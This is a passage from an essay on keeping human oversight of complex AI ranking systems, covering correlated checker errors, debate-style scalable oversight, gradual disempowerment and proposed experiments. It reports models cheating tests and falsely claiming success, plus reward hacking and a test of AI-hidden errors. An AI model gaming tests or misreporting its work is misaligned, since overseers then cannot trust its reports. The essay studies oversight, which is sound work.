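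Errors may also be correlated, because copies of one model share the same training. Suppose a company runs three AI checkers, and each misses 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, only 0.8% of faults get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But suppose one fault in ten is a kind that all three always miss, because they learned from the same data. Each checker can still miss 20% overall, but about 10% of faults get past all three. Adding more checkers of the same kind can't reduce the share of missed faults below 10%, and testing each checker separately would not reveal the difference.

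Bowkis and colleagues give some evidence that AI already misreports its work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Newer models have replaced both. The researchers say many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, but they worry that errors will become harder to find as AI takes on work that is harder to verify. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in December 2026, also reports that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

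Their argument applies only partly to ranking and scheduling. They stress that safety researchers can't release a dangerous AI to check whether they were wrong, but a platform can show a bad ranking to 1% of users and then withdraw it. The platform will discover an AI's mistaken forecast about clicks within days. A mistaken forecast about users' trust in news, or about how publishers will behave in two years, could go undetected through many tests. The risk of undetected errors is therefore greatest for the slow, hard-to-measure goals that Christiano worries about.

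Researchers are trying to make such judgements easier to check by breaking them into smaller ones, an approach called *scalable oversight*. In one version, called debate, two AI systems argue about an answer and a person judges the step on which they disagree. At the housing office, one AI might defend giving the flat to Family Q while another objects that 84% of the family's points come from waiting time. The official would only need to check the family's application date to find that someone had entered months as years. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this is enough when the smaller questions also need judgement, or when the answers depend on each other in ways that nobody has modelled.

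Patel reports that Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacks (ways to score well without doing the task) to help for the next few generations of models. Christiano doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligent AI under control. Controlling superintelligent AI is much harder than managing a news feed, so AI checkers could be useful on platforms for some time even if he is right.

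### Can people refuse the complexity?

People could also keep the systems simple enough to understand. In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, the economist Acemoglu (2026) calls for simpler metrics that are harder to game and for models confined to clearly defined areas, such as legal work. He criticises AI companies for retraining one large model for task after task, since each added skill may distort its performance elsewhere in ways nobody can foresee. X has the same problem when it retrains its ranking model.

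Shah and a commenter called Ofer disagreed under Clarke's post about whether companies would keep their systems divided into parts. Shah expected modularity to remain a key principle of AI systems, as it is in human organisations, with the parts communicating in ordinary language. Ofer replied that replacing even one person with software can make decisions much harder to explain. People can ask a newspaper editor why a story is on the front page, but it is harder to find out why Facebook's software showed someone a post. A system that people can understand also has to compete with others that companies optimise purely for profit or the time users spend on them.

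Clarke added that the best way to divide work may differ for AI. Human organisations have junior and senior staff partly because people need years to learn and to earn trust. An organisation made of AI could copy its most capable model into every job, so it might not need the divisions that let outsiders see who decided what. Shah accepted most of this and said his own argument for expecting about as much transparency as today was not particularly strong.

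Evidence from working systems supports both sides. X replaced hundreds of hand-made features with one model, as Ofer would expect. But YouTube's guardrail metrics are only weakly related to one another, so a very large system can be separable where it matters. Keeping systems separate can also cause faults, as it did at DoorDash, where a rule against merging systems would have prevented the repair.

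Companies can refuse complexity most easily when their competitors have to refuse it too. An airline loses nothing to its rivals by obeying a rest rule that binds them all, even though the rule makes every schedule more expensive. A similar rule could require any platform above a certain size to explain a post's rank from parts that an engineer can test separately. The rule would lower ranking quality by an amount that nobody can estimate well without building both versions. It would also need international agreement where companies compete across borders.

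### Will institutions slow things down enough?

Some researchers doubt that AI will change society quickly enough for people to lose control in this way. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society a great deal but remained tools. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to take decades to adopt AI fully, and to be most cautious where mistakes are most dangerous.

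Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) develop this view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announces their research organisation, STABL. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. AI may find drugs faster, for example, but clinical trials will still take years. They still think institutions should change. Regulators could look for safe ways to speed up trials, and societies should become more resilient to failures that aren't prevented, a defence they consider the most neglected.

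This gives people more time in hospitals, courts and power grids, where someone has to approve a change before it takes effect. A company that runs a ranking platform can replace its whole ranking model without asking anyone. The rules for such systems are also slow to arrive. Most EU countries missed the deadline for the Platform Work Directive, and lawmakers have postponed the AI Act's rules on human oversight. Slow institutions help people keep control only if they delay the use of AI by more than they delay the rules for it.

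People might also lose influence over institutions that keep their form. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and citizens. If AI does more of the work, companies and governments will have less reason to respond to what people want, even if no AI seizes power and elections continue. A delivery platform has to pay attention when its couriers walk out, but it could ignore them if robots made the deliveries. The paper adds that losing influence in one area can cause losses in others, because economic power affects politics and culture. This problem differs from Christiano's claim that people won't understand the systems, because a courier could understand the software perfectly and still have no way to change it.

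Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with a clear test of success and on open-ended tasks. In their first trials, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers that leading AI agents had written. This suggests that, for now, people will have to keep doing open-ended work such as deciding what a platform should measure. But Christiano predicted this gap when he said that AI would get better at measurable goals first. If it keeps growing, companies will have increasingly powerful tools for pursuing their metrics but not much more help in choosing them.

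### What would show who is right

Platforms could test Shah's reply with the experiments they already run. Before each A/B test, engineers would predict whether each important metric will rise, fall or stay about the same. They would use an AI assistant for a randomly chosen half of the tests. If the assistant raised the share of correct predictions from 60% to 70%, 200 tests in each half would be just enough to distinguish the improvement from chance. A platform that runs 10,000 experiments a year would complete those 400 tests in about two weeks.

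The predictions should cover quick outcomes and also slow ones, such as retention after a year or how publishers change their posts. If AI assistance improves both kinds of prediction, it is strengthening people's judgement where Christiano expects that judgement to fail. If it improves forecasts of clicks but leaves forecasts of slow outcomes no better than guesses, that would support his argument. The company could then remove the assistant for some later tests. Engineers who still predict better than they did before using it have learned something about the system, while those who do no better than before were relying on its answers.

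Bowkis and colleagues propose a test in which one team has an AI hide errors in a body of research and another team looks for them with AI help. A platform could run a similar test with errors such as a weight in the wrong units or a signal that rewards posts for already being at the top. Staff would record how many errors each AI checker misses and which ones. Using several checkers from different companies will help if they miss different errors, but if they all miss the same ones, the platform needs people or ordinary code to look for those.

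In another experiment, based on the watchdogs in Christiano's 2021 story, managers would receive 50 AI-written warnings about real past faults and 50 equally well-written warnings about faults that never existed, and decide which to investigate. If they choose mostly warnings about real faults, they can still use AI to find out what is wrong. If they do no better than chance, more warnings will not help them, however capable the AI is.

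Another sign would be how long companies take to explain serious faults, tracked over several years. If that time falls while ranking systems grow, people are getting better at managing the complexity. If it rises despite better tools and enough staff, or if companies start closing investigations because the metrics have recovered and nobody knows why, then fixing these systems is becoming too hard for people. Outsiders can't currently tell which is happening, because platforms rarely publish how long a fault lasted or who found it.
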